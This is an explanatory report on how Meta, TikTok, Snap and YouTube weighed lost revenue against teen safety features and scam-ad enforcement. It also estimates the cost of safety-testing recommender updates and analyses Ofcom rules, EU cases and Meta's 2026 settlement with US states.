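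The complaint about context has some merit for Project Daisy. The school districts' brief presents the project as a proven benefit that Meta gave up for money, but the leaked report shows that researchers were unsure whether to release it. The complaint is weaker for private accounts, because the August 2020 document records what each team recommended.

Meta also argued in the states' case that social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis and that research on it is at best uncertain. The US District Court for the Northern District of California responded in its order that a jury could understand "addictive" in the ordinary sense of compulsive use. Uncertainty about addiction is relevant to Take a Break, and perhaps to hidden likes, but it doesn't justify letting strangers send unwanted sexual messages to 13-year-olds, which is harmful regardless of the research on depression.

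Meta's best defence is its record of releasing protections. Meta says teenagers in the new accounts got less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. If that's right, the company accepted some of the loss that its growth team had warned about. But it did so five years after the first recommendation and a year after the states sued, so the release doesn't rule out that expected losses influenced its earlier decisions.

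Meta also points out that the share of American teenagers with major depression fell from 21 percent in 2021 to 15 percent in 2024. National figures like these reflect too many causes to show whether an earlier release would have helped.

### The limit on lost revenue from scam ads

Meta's documents on fraudulent advertising describe an explicit limit on how much revenue the company would lose for safety. Fortune (2025), drawing on a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta was willing to give up at most 0.15 percent of revenue, or about $135 million, to act against suspicious advertisers. Fortune describes this limit as a "guardrail", but it protected revenue, unlike the safety guardrails described earlier.

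The two figures imply total revenue of $90 billion, roughly half a year's revenue for Meta. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* cites a November 2024 document that put Meta's income from just the scam ads with higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. If the limit also covered six months, staff could have cut off only about 4 percent of that income before reaching the limit. They would have reached it sooner because some of the advertisers they blocked would have been honest.

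Meta also banned advertisers for fraud only when it was at least 95 percent certain. It often let those below the threshold continue, sometimes at higher prices. If a well-calibrated system is 85 percent certain that each of 100 advertisers is a fraudster, letting them all continue protects about 15 honest businesses and about 85 fraudsters. A high threshold can be a reasonable way to avoid punishing innocent people, so it is much weaker evidence that Meta was protecting its revenue than the 0.15 percent limit is.

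The documents show that Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue that came from scams, but worried that abrupt cuts would upset its business projections. The expected loss therefore seems to have determined how fast Meta acted. Meta also expected fines of up to $1 billion, far less than the roughly $7 billion a year it earned from these scam ads.

Meta replied that the documents present a selective view that distorts its approach to fraud, according to exchange4media's *Meta's 10% annual revenue comes from scam ads* (2025). Other documents could show that Meta raised the limit or made exceptions to it, but it would take a lot of contrary evidence to change the basic point that Meta set a maximum loss in advance.

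### TikTok, Snap and YouTube

TikTok managers limited how much the app's screen-time features could reduce use, according to documents in the Lieff Cabraser brief. Another limit applied to a change that made feeds less repetitive. The public version of the brief hides both figures, so outsiders can't judge how strict the limits were. Such a limit is odd for a screen-time tool, which can work only by reducing time spent, but one planning document stated, "Our goal is not to reduce time spent."

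In late 2022, TikTok's safety team proposed a cap on daily use that teenagers could not get around. The government relations team, which wanted something to show critics in Washington and Brussels, preferred a default that teenagers could turn off. In 2023, TikTok released a 60-minute limit that users could dismiss by typing a four-digit code. In TikTok's tests of its screen-time tools, neither minors' average session length nor the number of daily users fell.

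In 2021, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and locked them out overnight. TikTok's parent company could therefore build a hard limit, but it chose not to use one in the United States. According to internal documents, staff rejected stronger options because they might reduce the time people spent on the app.

TikTok considered turning off notifications to teenagers during school hours but decided against it after an internal analysis forecast a fall in daily users. It offered a feed without personalisation only in Europe because, according to a document, advertising revenue would fall if American users could choose it too.

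Snap's case is simpler because the company had already released the protection. Snapchat used to send no push notifications between midnight and 7 a.m. An A/B test found that daily use rose when Snap removed these quiet hours, and the lawyers say it dropped them after staff described them as an obstacle to growth. The size of the increase is hidden. Snap appears to have based its decision on a measured gain, not just a forecast, although the brief quotes very little of the document.

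YouTube introduced optional reminders to take a break in 2018 and turned them on by default for users aged 13 to 17 in 2021, three years before Instagram did the same. But it was much slower to apply such protections to American teenagers who gave a false age. It began using software to estimate users' ages in Europe in late 2020, and didn't announce the same step for the United States until February 2025.

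YouTube says the task was technically difficult and that mistakes would put some adults on restricted accounts. Neal Mohan, its chief executive, testified that the company was by then "willing to take that financial hit" because its models had become accurate enough. The school districts' lawyers say the real reason for the delay was the revenue loss YouTube had forecast before the announcement.

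The two explanations are hard to separate, because when YouTube mistakes an adult for a minor, it also can't show that person personalised ads. A more accurate model would annoy fewer adults and lose less revenue. But YouTube was already using estimated ages in the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe to turn on break reminders and limit repetitive recommendations for teenagers, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why American teenagers had to wait. European and British rules had required YouTube to act before its models were as good as it wanted, and no such rule applied in the United States.

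## How much does safety testing delay updates to a recommender?

Safety testing can also delay updates that would make money. Suppose a team expects a new ranking to raise engagement, but the platform keeps it from most users until staff have checked whether it spreads harmful content. Howard and colleagues count this delay as a cost of safety assessment, because the platform earns less than if it had released the update sooner. They don't estimate the loss, which depends mostly on whether the safety check needs extra time or can use a test the platform is already running.

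### What a wait costs

For a platform with annual revenue of $200 billion, somewhat less than Meta now earns, an update that raises revenue by 0.1 percent is worth about $200 million a year, or $0.55 million a day. Delaying the update by 28 days costs about $15 million, so the company still gets about $185 million of the first year's gain.

The loss is smaller if some users have the update during the wait:

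revenue lost = daily revenue × gain from the update × days of delay × (1 − share of users who have it)

| Safety check | Extra days | Users with the update meanwhile | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check after the A/B test | 28 | None | $15.3 million |
| Separate check, with the update live for half of users | 28 | 50% | $7.7 million |
| A/B test extended by two weeks | 14 | 10% | $6.9 million |
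| Safety data from the same A/B test, with a day to read them | 1 | 10% | $0.5 million |

One delayed update hardly matters to a company of this size, but if a rule delays 50 such updates a year by 28 days each, the company loses about $770 million a year, or 0.4 percent of revenue. It could lose more if engineers have to wait for one result before starting on the next idea.

But the calculation treats the gain as certain, and nobody knows what an update is worth before testing it. Many turn out to be worth nothing, so delaying them loses no revenue.

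For a small service, the wait matters much less. With revenue of $200 million a year, the same 28-day delay would cost about $15,000, probably less than the wages of the people doing the check.

### Using a test that is already running

The easiest way to check an update's safety is to add safety metrics to its A/B test. The platform has to run the test anyway to find out whether the update raises engagement, and it can compare the same two groups of users to see whether the update also raises harm.

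A test that can confirm a tiny gain in engagement is also fairly good at detecting changes in harm. In the earlier example of an app that people use for 50 minutes a day on average, detecting a 0.1 percent change in daily use would take 16 million users per group. With that many users, the test could also detect a change of about 3 percent in a harm that reaches one user in a thousand. The safety team would need no extra users or days if it could measure the harm.

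If a large platform needs a more precise result, it can usually include more users in the test instead of running it longer. A service with only 10 million users would have to run the test longer, so that more people encountered the harm, or accept a less precise result.

Adding users to a test doesn't help with harms that develop slowly or complaints that take a long time to file and decide. If filing and deciding a complaint takes five days on average, a 14-day test will miss many of the harmful posts that people saw in its last few days. The comparison is still fair if complaints take equally long in both groups, but it uses fewer cases.

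Human review can be slow too, but a platform can speed it up by hiring more reviewers, which for an important update would be cheaper than waiting. By the earlier estimate, reviewers would have to check about 1.9 million views from each of two versions of a feed to detect a 5 percent difference in their violative view rates. If a reviewer checks 500 views a day and costs the company $200 a day, about 540 reviewers could finish within a 14-day test for around $1.5 million, which is less than the update would earn in three days.

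### Ofcom's testing measure

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to manage the risk that their algorithms will show people illegal content. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) recommends that platforms collect safety metrics whenever they test changes to a recommender on their users. The recommendation is part of a code of practice, and companies can meet their legal duties in other ways.

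The measure covers services that already run such tests and have a medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal harm, including terrorism, child sexual abuse material, hate offences and illegal drugs. It doesn't cover systems that recommend only products, only a user's own photos, or people and groups to connect with. A platform would therefore collect the metrics when it tests its main feed, but not when it tests its suggestions of accounts to follow.

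Platforms in scope should record three things for each version they test:

- how many illegal items moderators identified;
- how many times users saw or interacted with each item (its impressions);
- how many different users encountered it (its reach).

Impressions and reach together show how concentrated the exposure is, which a violative view rate does not.

Platforms may count posts that break their own rules instead of illegal ones, and may include complaints from outside the UK. This makes the metrics less precise, but staff don't have to judge every post against British criminal law. Platforms may also use other metrics that are equally informative.

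They should then keep a log that describes each adjustment, the test results, the safety metrics and the reason for the final decision. Engineers and safety staff should be able to read the log and consult it before making further adjustments. Cutting the weight on comments from 15 to 3, as in the earlier example, would need an entry, but emergency changes and changes that the platform doesn't release to UK users would be exempt.

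The measure doesn't require a platform to act on its test results. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, objected to this, as did the children's charity NSPCC and the Integrity Institute. Ofcom replied that a single test may not give a meaningful result, and that a change which reduces illegal content might increase another kind of harm. Both points are true, but they are reasons to weigh the evidence carefully. A platform could do that and still be required to justify releasing an update that several good tests had shown to be harmful.

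The measure can hardly delay an update because it sets no limit on harm. A platform could record that a new ranking had increased views of illegal posts by 10 percent, record its reasons for going ahead, and release the ranking the same day. The platform would still have a general duty under the Act to manage the risk.

### What Ofcom thinks it costs

Ofcom based its estimate of the set-up cost on a conversation with Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on recommender systems, who said that one safety metric she helped to create took 2,000 hours of work. At British wages, that comes to between £70,000 and £140,000. Ofcom adds between £17,500 and £35,000 a year for maintenance. It expects the set-up cost to be near or below £70,000, because many platforms already collect the complaints data they need.

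Ofcom also lists a longer product cycle among the ongoing costs, since staff need time to review the new figures and decide what to do. Its earlier proposal described this only as extra staff time, and the final version doesn't estimate lost revenue either. For the largest platforms, lost revenue could easily be the bigger cost. At $1.30 to the pound, £140,000 is about what the update in the example would earn in eight hours. Leaving out lost revenue is reasonable for a measure that requires no wait, but it means the estimate is little help in judging what a stricter rule would cost.

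Companies thought even this measure was too demanding. LinkedIn said many adjustments never reach users and proposed checking safety metrics only once, twice or four times a year. Ofcom answered that engineers can also learn from versions they reject. Google said the measure would apply to changes too small to warrant it. Ofcom replied that any change worth testing for engagement also warrants a safety test.

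Ofcom's argument is the stronger one when the platform can calculate the metrics automatically, because once the system exists, adding two or three figures to a test that already tracks dozens takes little work. Its argument is weaker if staff have to investigate every apparent rise in harm, because a platform that runs hundreds of tests will get many false alarms. If a platform tested 200 changes that had no effect on harm, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about ten would appear to change the level of harm, and about five of those would appear to increase it.

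Snap, Meta and Google also said that the measure should not discourage platforms from running tests. The measure covers only services that already test, so a company could in theory avoid it by stopping its tests. Ofcom considers this unlikely because tests are commercially valuable. That seems right, since a platform that gave up A/B tests to save £140,000 would no longer know which of its updates made money.

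### Rules published since 2024

In June 2025, Ofcom proposed further measures to stop illegal content from going viral. According to the law firm Bates Wells, one would require platforms to keep illegal content out of users' suggested feeds. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), which the regulator updated with its final decisions on November 16, 2026, recommends that certain services remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds. This measure still has to go through Parliament.

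The filter applies to posts, whichever version of the ranking selects them, so it doesn't require delaying a new ranking. A platform would have to check that an update didn't bypass the filter, but it could do that with an automated test before release.

### Assessing risk before a major change

The Online Safety Act requires a company to assess the risks of a significant change to its service before making it. Ofcom's examples include giving a recommender new goals, adding a new machine learning model and replacing the whole system. YouTube's switch from views to watch time would probably have qualified.

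The company carries out this assessment itself and doesn't need Ofcom's approval to proceed, so the delay depends on how thorough the company is and how early it starts. If staff assess the risks while engineers are still building the system, the assessment may not delay the release at all.

A company could try to avoid an assessment by splitting a significant change into many small adjustments. Ofcom's testing measure partly addresses this, since each adjustment the company tests would appear in the log. Ofcom also worries that companies could avoid an assessment by accident, as small increases in risk add up.

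In March 2026, Ofcom (2026) demanded "an end to product testing on children" and asked six major services to confirm that they had assessed significant updates before releasing them. Ofcom (2026) reported in May that five had agreed to notify it whenever they updated a risk assessment before a significant change, which goes further than the law requires. TikTok agreed to do so only "where required". Advance notice lets the regulator raise concerns, but it delays an update only if the company chooses to wait for a response.

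The European Union's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A major redesign of a recommender could require this pre-launch assessment, but a small change to one weight probably would not.

TikTok Lite was an early test of the EU rule. In April 2024, TikTok launched this smaller version of its app in France and Spain with a programme that gave people points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The European Commission suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risks beforehand, especially of addiction among children. It opened proceedings on April 22, and TikTok suspended the programme two days later. In August,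 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

The Commission closed the case without deciding whether TikTok had broken the law. The programme also paid people to use the app and did not change how it ranked videos, so the case is only indirect evidence about recommenders. Still, an assessment before launch would have delayed a programme that lasted only weeks, and it might have led TikTok not to launch it.

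### How long do reviews take?

There is little public evidence about how long updates normally wait. Several of the platform tests described earlier lasted between 14 and 60 days, which gives a rough idea of the wait. Ofcom understands that tests don't typically run for more than several weeks. But these figures cover whole tests, and the companies might have run them for just as long without any safety metrics.

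Review meetings can add to the wait. An employee of one platform told Howard and colleagues that a committee from the product, engineering and safety teams reviews the results of each proposed change and makes a binding decision. This gives safety staff real influence, which they lack if they can only comment on someone else's decision. The delay depends on how often the committee meets and how many changes it reviews.

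Meta has tried to speed up its reviews. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Until then, updates had generally needed approval from human reviewers before launch. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, along with any requirements the team had to meet. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complex issues.

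In the example, replacing a one-week review with an instant one would save $3.8 million per update. It could also improve safety if human reviewers used the time saved to examine the most dangerous changes more closely. But the questionnaire relies on the product team to describe the risks, and that team wants to release its update. NPR also reported that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including risks to young people, where a mistaken "low-risk" label would do the most damage.

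The report shows that Meta thought review time was worth reducing, but not how long reviews took or how many harmful updates they stopped. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the old process was too slow or the new one is too permissive.

### Choosing which updates to check

A large platform can check every update with automatic metrics, but people can closely review only a few for safety. Howard and colleagues write that large services may change their recommenders hundreds of times a day, although Ofcom, citing the same research, says hundreds a week. At 200 updates a day, the human review described above would cost about $300 million a day, more than half of the company's revenue.

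Suppose a platform has 100 updates ready, each worth 0.1 percent of revenue, and one of them is seriously harmful. A thorough check takes 14 extra days and always catches the harmful one. The platform can check all 100 or only the ten that look most dangerous, which have an 80 percent chance of including the harmful one.

| Updates checked | Revenue lost to delay | Chance of catching the harmful update |
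|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% |
| The ten most dangerous | $77 million | 80% |
| All 100 | $767 million | 100% |

Checking the ten most dangerous updates costs $77 million and gives an 80 percent chance of success. Checking the other 90 costs $690 million more and adds only 20 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but whenever staff can predict reasonably well which updates are dangerous, checking those updates provides most of the benefit for a small share of the total cost.

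An update is a good candidate for closer checking if, for example, it draws posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, puts more weight on an action that harmful posts attract, or affects teenagers more than adults. An update that makes the same ranking run faster needs only a quick test to confirm that the feed stays the same.

The right amount of checking also depends on the service. Howard and colleagues suggest that a public broadcaster might test every change intensively, because its audience would be unforgiving of a bad recommendation. A large social platform could rely on user feedback for routine changes and save more active testing for fixed intervals and unusual designs. A small news service might run a ready-made harm detector only before major changes. A platform that checks selectively also needs a holdout to measure the combined effect of whatever it misses.

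### Releasing an update in stages

A platform can reduce both the losses from waiting and the damage from a bad update by releasing updates gradually. Howard and colleagues describe good practice as starting with staff, paid testers or other trusted users, then moving to larger groups only if the feedback is positive on balance.

Suppose the platform gives the update to 1 percent of users for two days, 10 percent for five days and 50 percent for seven days, then releases it to everyone. The 14-day rollout costs $5.5 million, compared with $7.7 million if nobody had the update during that time. If staff find a serious problem at the end of the second stage, the total exposure equals about half a day of full release. If the platform had instead released the update to everyone at once and found the problem after a week, the exposure would have been more than 13 times as great.

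The early stages of a rollout protect users only if they include enough people to reveal a problem. One percent of users is 30 million people on a platform with 3 billion users, but only 100,000 on a platform with 10 million. The smaller platform would probably detect only a large increase in a rare harm. It might also have to rely at first on interviews and surveys, which can reveal an unexpected problem but can't measure small changes.

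Ofcom describes a faster method called multi-armed bandit testing. As results come in, the platform gradually moves users to whichever version does best on a chosen metric, instead of keeping the groups fixed as in an ordinary A/B test. The platform therefore starts to benefit from a good update before the test ends.

If the test optimises for clicks, however, it can also move people towards a more harmful version. Suppose the more harmful of two versions gets more clicks. Each starts with half the users, and after four days the more harmful one gets 90 percent. Over 14 days, it accounts for 79 percent of use, compared with 50 percent in an ordinary A/B test. A platform could prevent some of this extra exposure by limiting how many users the test can move until the safety results are clear.

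Bandit tests can also make Ofcom's metrics misleading, because the groups are different sizes. Suppose version A gets 90 million views, of which 900 are of illegal posts, and version B gets 10 million, of which 150 are. Version A has six times as many illegal views, but version B is more dangerous, with 15 per million views compared with 10 for version A. A platform that uses these tests has to compare rates instead of totals.

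### What catching a bad update is worth

One person from the technology industry told Howard and colleagues that checking an algorithm before it goes live is safer and cheaper than checking it afterwards. If engineers find a problem before release, they can keep the old version, but after release they may have to find the cause among hundreds of other changes while the harm continues.

Finding and fixing a fault in a recommender can take months. The Verge reported in 2022 that Facebook's engineers had noticed a surge of misinformation in people's feeds in October 2021. The ranking system was failing to demote posts as it should have, and views of misinformation had risen by as much as 30 percent. The engineers could not find the cause at first, and the surges kept returning until they fixed the fault in March. Meta said that the fault had no meaningful long-term effect on its metrics. Safety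 metrics revealed the problem but not its cause. A log of past changes and their effects, like the one Ofcom recommends, is meant to help engineers find the cause.

The value of a safety check depends on how likely it is to find a problem and how much harm that problem would cause. Suppose a particular harm normally affects a million people a month on a large platform. An update has a 2 percent chance of raising that number by 20 percent, and without a check, staff would take six months to notice. A check that always catches the problem would save an average of 24,000 people from being affected for a month.

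If the safety check delays the update by 28 days, the company loses $15.3 million, or about $640 for each person spared. If the safety data come from the existing A/B test and take only one extra day to read, the loss is about $23 per person spared. Paying $640 would be far too much to spare someone a month of clickbait, but cheap for sparing them a month of unwanted sexual messages.

The company may not see it that way, since it bears the cost of the delay while others bear much of the harm. It does benefit somewhat from catching bad updates. Ofcom points out that fewer illegal posts in the feed mean fewer reports for moderators to handle. But a platform that considers only its own costs will check less than would be best for everyone affected.

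Companies may also avoid testing because they don't want to find problems. Howard and colleagues note that a platform that finds its recommender promoting illegal content could face enforcement action or damage to its reputation. Keeping assessments confidential, or showing them only to the regulator, might encourage platforms to test more thoroughly, but it would also make it harder for outside researchers to check the quality of the assessments.

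A short check will not catch every bad update. Delaying Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" by another 28 days would not have shown how publishers would respond. A staged release might have shown this if Facebook had kept a large share of users on each version for long enough.

### Could platforms test recommenders like drugs?

A much stricter approach would require proof of safety before release, as regulators do for medicines. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an American agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. His proposal was for dangerous algorithms in general, but it is easy to apply to recommenders.

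Large platforms already use some of the methods of drug trials. A/B tests are randomised trials, a staged release expands from small groups to large ones as drug trials do, and a holdout can reveal effects that appear only after approval. A drug-style system would add two requirements that platforms normally lack: the company would have to state in advance what result would count as a failure, and someone outside the company would decide whether the update had passed.

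This would make inconvenient results harder to ignore, but applying it to every update would be very expensive. If 50 updates a year each waited six months, the platform in the example would lose about $5 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of its revenue. The platform would also have to delay updates that reduced harm, unless the rules made an exception for them.

Limiting the system to major changes would reduce the burden, but regulators would have to decide which changes are major. Howard and colleagues say this question needs more research. A pill has the same ingredients after approval, but a recommender keeps learning from its users and gets new posts to rank every second, so a version that passed a trial in January might behave quite differently by June. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators concentrate on how a company develops and tests its products instead of approving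 particular designs.

Consent is another difficulty. People in a drug trial are told the risks and agree to take part, while most people in an A/B test have only accepted the platform's terms of service. Howard and colleagues say that telling users about individual experiments is desirable, but may be impractical when there are so many and could change how people behave. They suggest that an outside body should ideally review the ethics of such experiments. Reviewing every small test separately would bring back the delay, so reviewers would probably have to approve types of experiment in advance.

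A regulator could treat safety tests the same way. It could approve the metrics, the number of users and the largest acceptable rise in harm, and then let a platform release any update that passed. Updates would rarely have to wait longer than their A/B tests take, but the regulator would need a way to check the data, because the platform would still run the tests and count the harm.

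## Do lawsuits, regulators and competitors change the calculation?

A platform that delays a protection keeps the revenue the protection would have cost. Courts and regulators can take some of that money or order the change, and competitors affect how much revenue a platform loses by becoming safer. In 2026, American states won large changes to how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram, but Meta's payments are small compared with its revenue.

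### What Meta agreed to

The trial in Oakland lasted little more than a week. On August 26, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce, between Meta and the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denied any liability. PPC Land (2026) sets out the agreement clause by clause. These are the main terms for users under 18 in the places that settled:

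| Measure | What Meta must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Interrupt after 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use | Late December 2026 |
| Chronological feed | Let teenagers make it their default home feed | Late December 2026 |
| Time limit | Allow two hours a day by default, counting both apps together | Late February 2027 |
| Night block | Close the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. by default | Late February 2027 |
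| Notifications | Mute most of them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | Late February 2027 |
| Likes | Hide the counts on everyone's posts by default | Late February 2027 |
| Age checks | Assess the age of every user | August 2027 |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block, or make hidden likes visible, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). This design is much stronger than the optional settings Meta released earlier, which few teenagers turned on.

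The time limit has large exceptions. Messages and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it, so a teenager who has spent two hours on Reels can still watch a 25-minute video. Meta isn't allowed to suggest this when the two hours run out. But as PPC Land points out, Meta now has a reason to move teenagers towards long videos and the ads in them.

The limits also depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. If Meta uses a commercial age-checking method, it may mistake no more than 3 percent of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10 percent of those aged 16 and 17. For methods it builds itself, the maximum error rates start at 7 and 14 percent and fall to 5 and 10 percent a year later. Out of a million users aged 13 to 15, a 3 percent error rate would leave 30,000 with adult accounts, probably including many of those who tried hardest to avoid the limits.

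### What the judgment leaves alone

Meta keeps control of its value model and outcome metric. Its settlement with US states leaves its core recommendation business largely intact, according to *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2026).

Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed within 10 days of identifying a new teenage account. It must repeat the offer every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and it may not preselect either answer. Repeated offers should lead more teenagers to choose the chronological feed than a setting buried in a menu would, but those who ignore the offers keep the personalised feed.

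Meta must also maintain measures that interrupt repeated exposure to posts that are harmless individually but harmful in large numbers, such as those about dieting, muscular bodies or emotional distress. Meta says Instagram already has such measures; Facebook must have them by February. The agreement does not cap how many of these posts a teenager may see.

Commentators disagree about whether Meta's teen safety settlement limits infinite scroll, the design in which a feed never ends. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) lists curbs on infinite scroll among the settlement's design changes. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, says in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the settlement doesn't address it. The terms support King, because the pauses interrupt the feed but don't give it an end.

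An independent auditor with access to raw data and internal documents will check whether Meta complies. Meta must correct any serious weakness the auditor finds but can reject other recommendations. The auditor will produce five reports and publish a summary of each. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the underlying data.

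Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer who testified at the trial, wants an independent party to measure the harm young people experience. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, similarly argues for judging the settlement by whether harm falls. A compliance audit can't establish that. For example, it could show that Instagram closes at midnight, but not whether fewer 13-year-olds receive unwanted sexual messages.

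### Why the totals differ

News reports have put the value of the settlement at $12 billion, $17 billion and $18 billion. PPC Land added up the payments listed in the agreement:

| Payment | Guaranteed | Only if rivals follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to the states | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion |
| States' legal costs | $0.08 billion | None |
| Separate privacy claims | $0.46 billion | None |
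| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion |

The guaranteed total is therefore about $12.2 billion and the maximum about $17.2 billion. The privacy claims concern the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which outside companies obtained Facebook users' data, and have nothing to do with teenagers.

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion is guaranteed. That total evidently includes Texas, which settled separately. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reaches roughly $18 billion by adding more than $1 billion for Texas to the $17.1 billion that the states announced. Some reports mix figures that include Texas with figures that don't. Rossini, for instance, describes $12.7 billion as about 70 percent of $17 billion, but it is about 70 percent of $18 billion.

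### How the payments compare with Meta's revenue

Rossini estimates that $17 billion is roughly 1 percent of what Meta will earn over the ten years. The share is smaller at Meta's current revenue, which was $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $258 billion a year. The guaranteed payments total about 17 days of that revenue. They average $1.2 billion a year, or 0.47 percent of annual revenue, and the maximum would be 0.67 percent.

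Spreading the payments over ten years lowers their cost further. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the guaranteed payments are worth about $10 billion today. Meta told investors to expect a legal charge of about that size in the third quarter, and said its other forecasts from July had not changed.

The charge equals about 15 percent of the quarter's revenue, so it noticeably reduces that quarter's profit. In the previous quarter, a legal charge of $2.4 billion helped cut Meta's operating margin to 31 percent, and profit fell by 8 percent. But advertising revenue grew by 26 percent in the third quarter.

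Those results can't show what the new limits will cost, because Meta did not have to change its apps until after the third quarter ended. The unchanged forecasts are also weak evidence, because they covered 2026 and most of the limits begin in 2027.

### What the limits may do to teenagers' use

No deadline for changing the apps had passed by early December 2026, and there was no public data on how the limits affect teenagers' use. The auditor's first public summary was more than a year away when the judge signed the agreement.

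A cap on daily use affects heavy users most. Suppose five teenagers spend 30, 60, 90, 150 and 240 minutes a day on Meta's apps. A two-hour limit would affect only two of them, but the group's total time would fall from 570 minutes to 420, or by 26 percent. The actual fall would be smaller if parents lifted the limit, or if teenagers passed as adults or spent the extra time on long videos.

The revenue Meta loses this way could be about as large as the settlement payments. If teenagers in the settling states brought in 1 percent of Meta's revenue and saw a quarter fewer ads, the company would lose about $650 million a year. At 2 percent, it would lose $1.3 billion, slightly more than the guaranteed payments. These shares are invented, but the calculation supports Rossini's view that the design changes matter more than the money.

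Teenagers may also move to other apps. If a teenager reaches the limit on Instagram and then watches similar videos on TikTok for as long as before, Meta loses revenue and the teenager gets little benefit. The agreement has unusual clauses to deal with this.

### The clauses that depend on rivals

Meta's time limit and night block for teenagers last five years. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules, the limits become stricter and continue until 2036. Teenagers could then spend only an hour a day on each of Facebook and Instagram, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The daytime allowance would halve for someone who uses only Instagram, but would not change for someone who splits two hours equally between the two apps.

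Each rival can accept the rules by settling with a state, by coming under a law that imposes them, or by adopting them voluntarily and having an auditor certify the result. Each must also accept similar age checks. The stricter terms start only if all three companies take part. If each had an independent 60 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of all three agreeing would be about 22 percent.

A new app can also prevent or end the stricter terms. It counts as a rival if, for four months in a row, at least 5 million American teenagers a month use it for an average of 30 minutes a day. This protects Meta from losing teenage users to a new app with no time limit after accepting a one-hour limit itself.

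The extra $5.02 billion also depends on rivals with annual profits above $10 billion owing the states at least as much as Meta's extra payments. States therefore have a direct financial reason to pursue Google and TikTok. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty for imposing rules on a company's competitors and has found no precedent for it.

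The bounty would add about $500 million a year to Meta's payments, or only 0.2 percent of its current revenue. If Meta would otherwise lose more than that to apps without time limits, it gains when the states succeed. Michigan Public (2026) describes the arrangement as an apparent attempt to reduce the competitive harm if rivals don't follow.

Google and TikTok did not immediately respond to requests for comment from PBS News. A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states also settle. Some of the settlement's wording matches Meta's agreement, but Keller finds TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" by comparison.

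Alabama's deal could even weaken Meta's limits there. If a state gives one of Meta's rivals easier terms on time limits, age checks or auditing, it must adjust Meta's terms to match. But for two years, if Meta agrees to stricter time limits with any other state, all the settling states get them too. The agreement can therefore become stricter or looser without another trial, and weak deals with TikTok would tend to loosen it.

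### Would platforms gain if all of them were safer?

C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, told Fortune (2026) that "this framework will only work if all our peers join us." This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both act selfishly.

Suppose two platforms each choose a safe or an unsafe feed and earn these invented profits. Platform A's profit comes first in each cell.

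| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 95, 95 | 85, 100 |
| **A is unsafe** | 100, 85 | 90, 90 |

If B runs a safe feed, A earns 100 with an unsafe feed and 95 with a safe one. If B runs an unsafe feed, A earns 90 with an unsafe feed and 85 with a safe one. A therefore earns 5 more from the unsafe feed in either case, and so does B, so both choose it and earn 90. Each would earn 95 if both feeds were safe, so an enforceable agreement to run safe feeds would raise both companies' profits.

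This assumes that two safe platforms earn more than two unsafe ones. Suppose instead that two unsafe platforms earn 100 each, and that an unsafe platform with a safe rival earns 105.

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 95, 95 | 85, 105 |
| **A is unsafe** | 105, 85 | 100, 100 |

Both platforms still choose the unsafe feed, but an agreement to drop it would now reduce each company's profit from 100 to 95, so only outside pressure would make them change it.

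The amount of pressure matters. Suppose a court or regulator charges each unsafe platform a penalty in the second example:

| Penalty | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Both stay unsafe and prefer it that way |
| Between 5 and 10 | Both stay unsafe, although both would earn more if both were safe |
| Between 10 and 15 | Each is safe if it expects the other to be safe, and unsafe otherwise |
| Above 15 | Each is safe whatever the other does |

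With a penalty of 7, two unsafe platforms earn 93 each, less than the 95 each would earn if both were safe. But if only one is unsafe, it earns 98, so the penalty creates a prisoner's dilemma that did not exist before.

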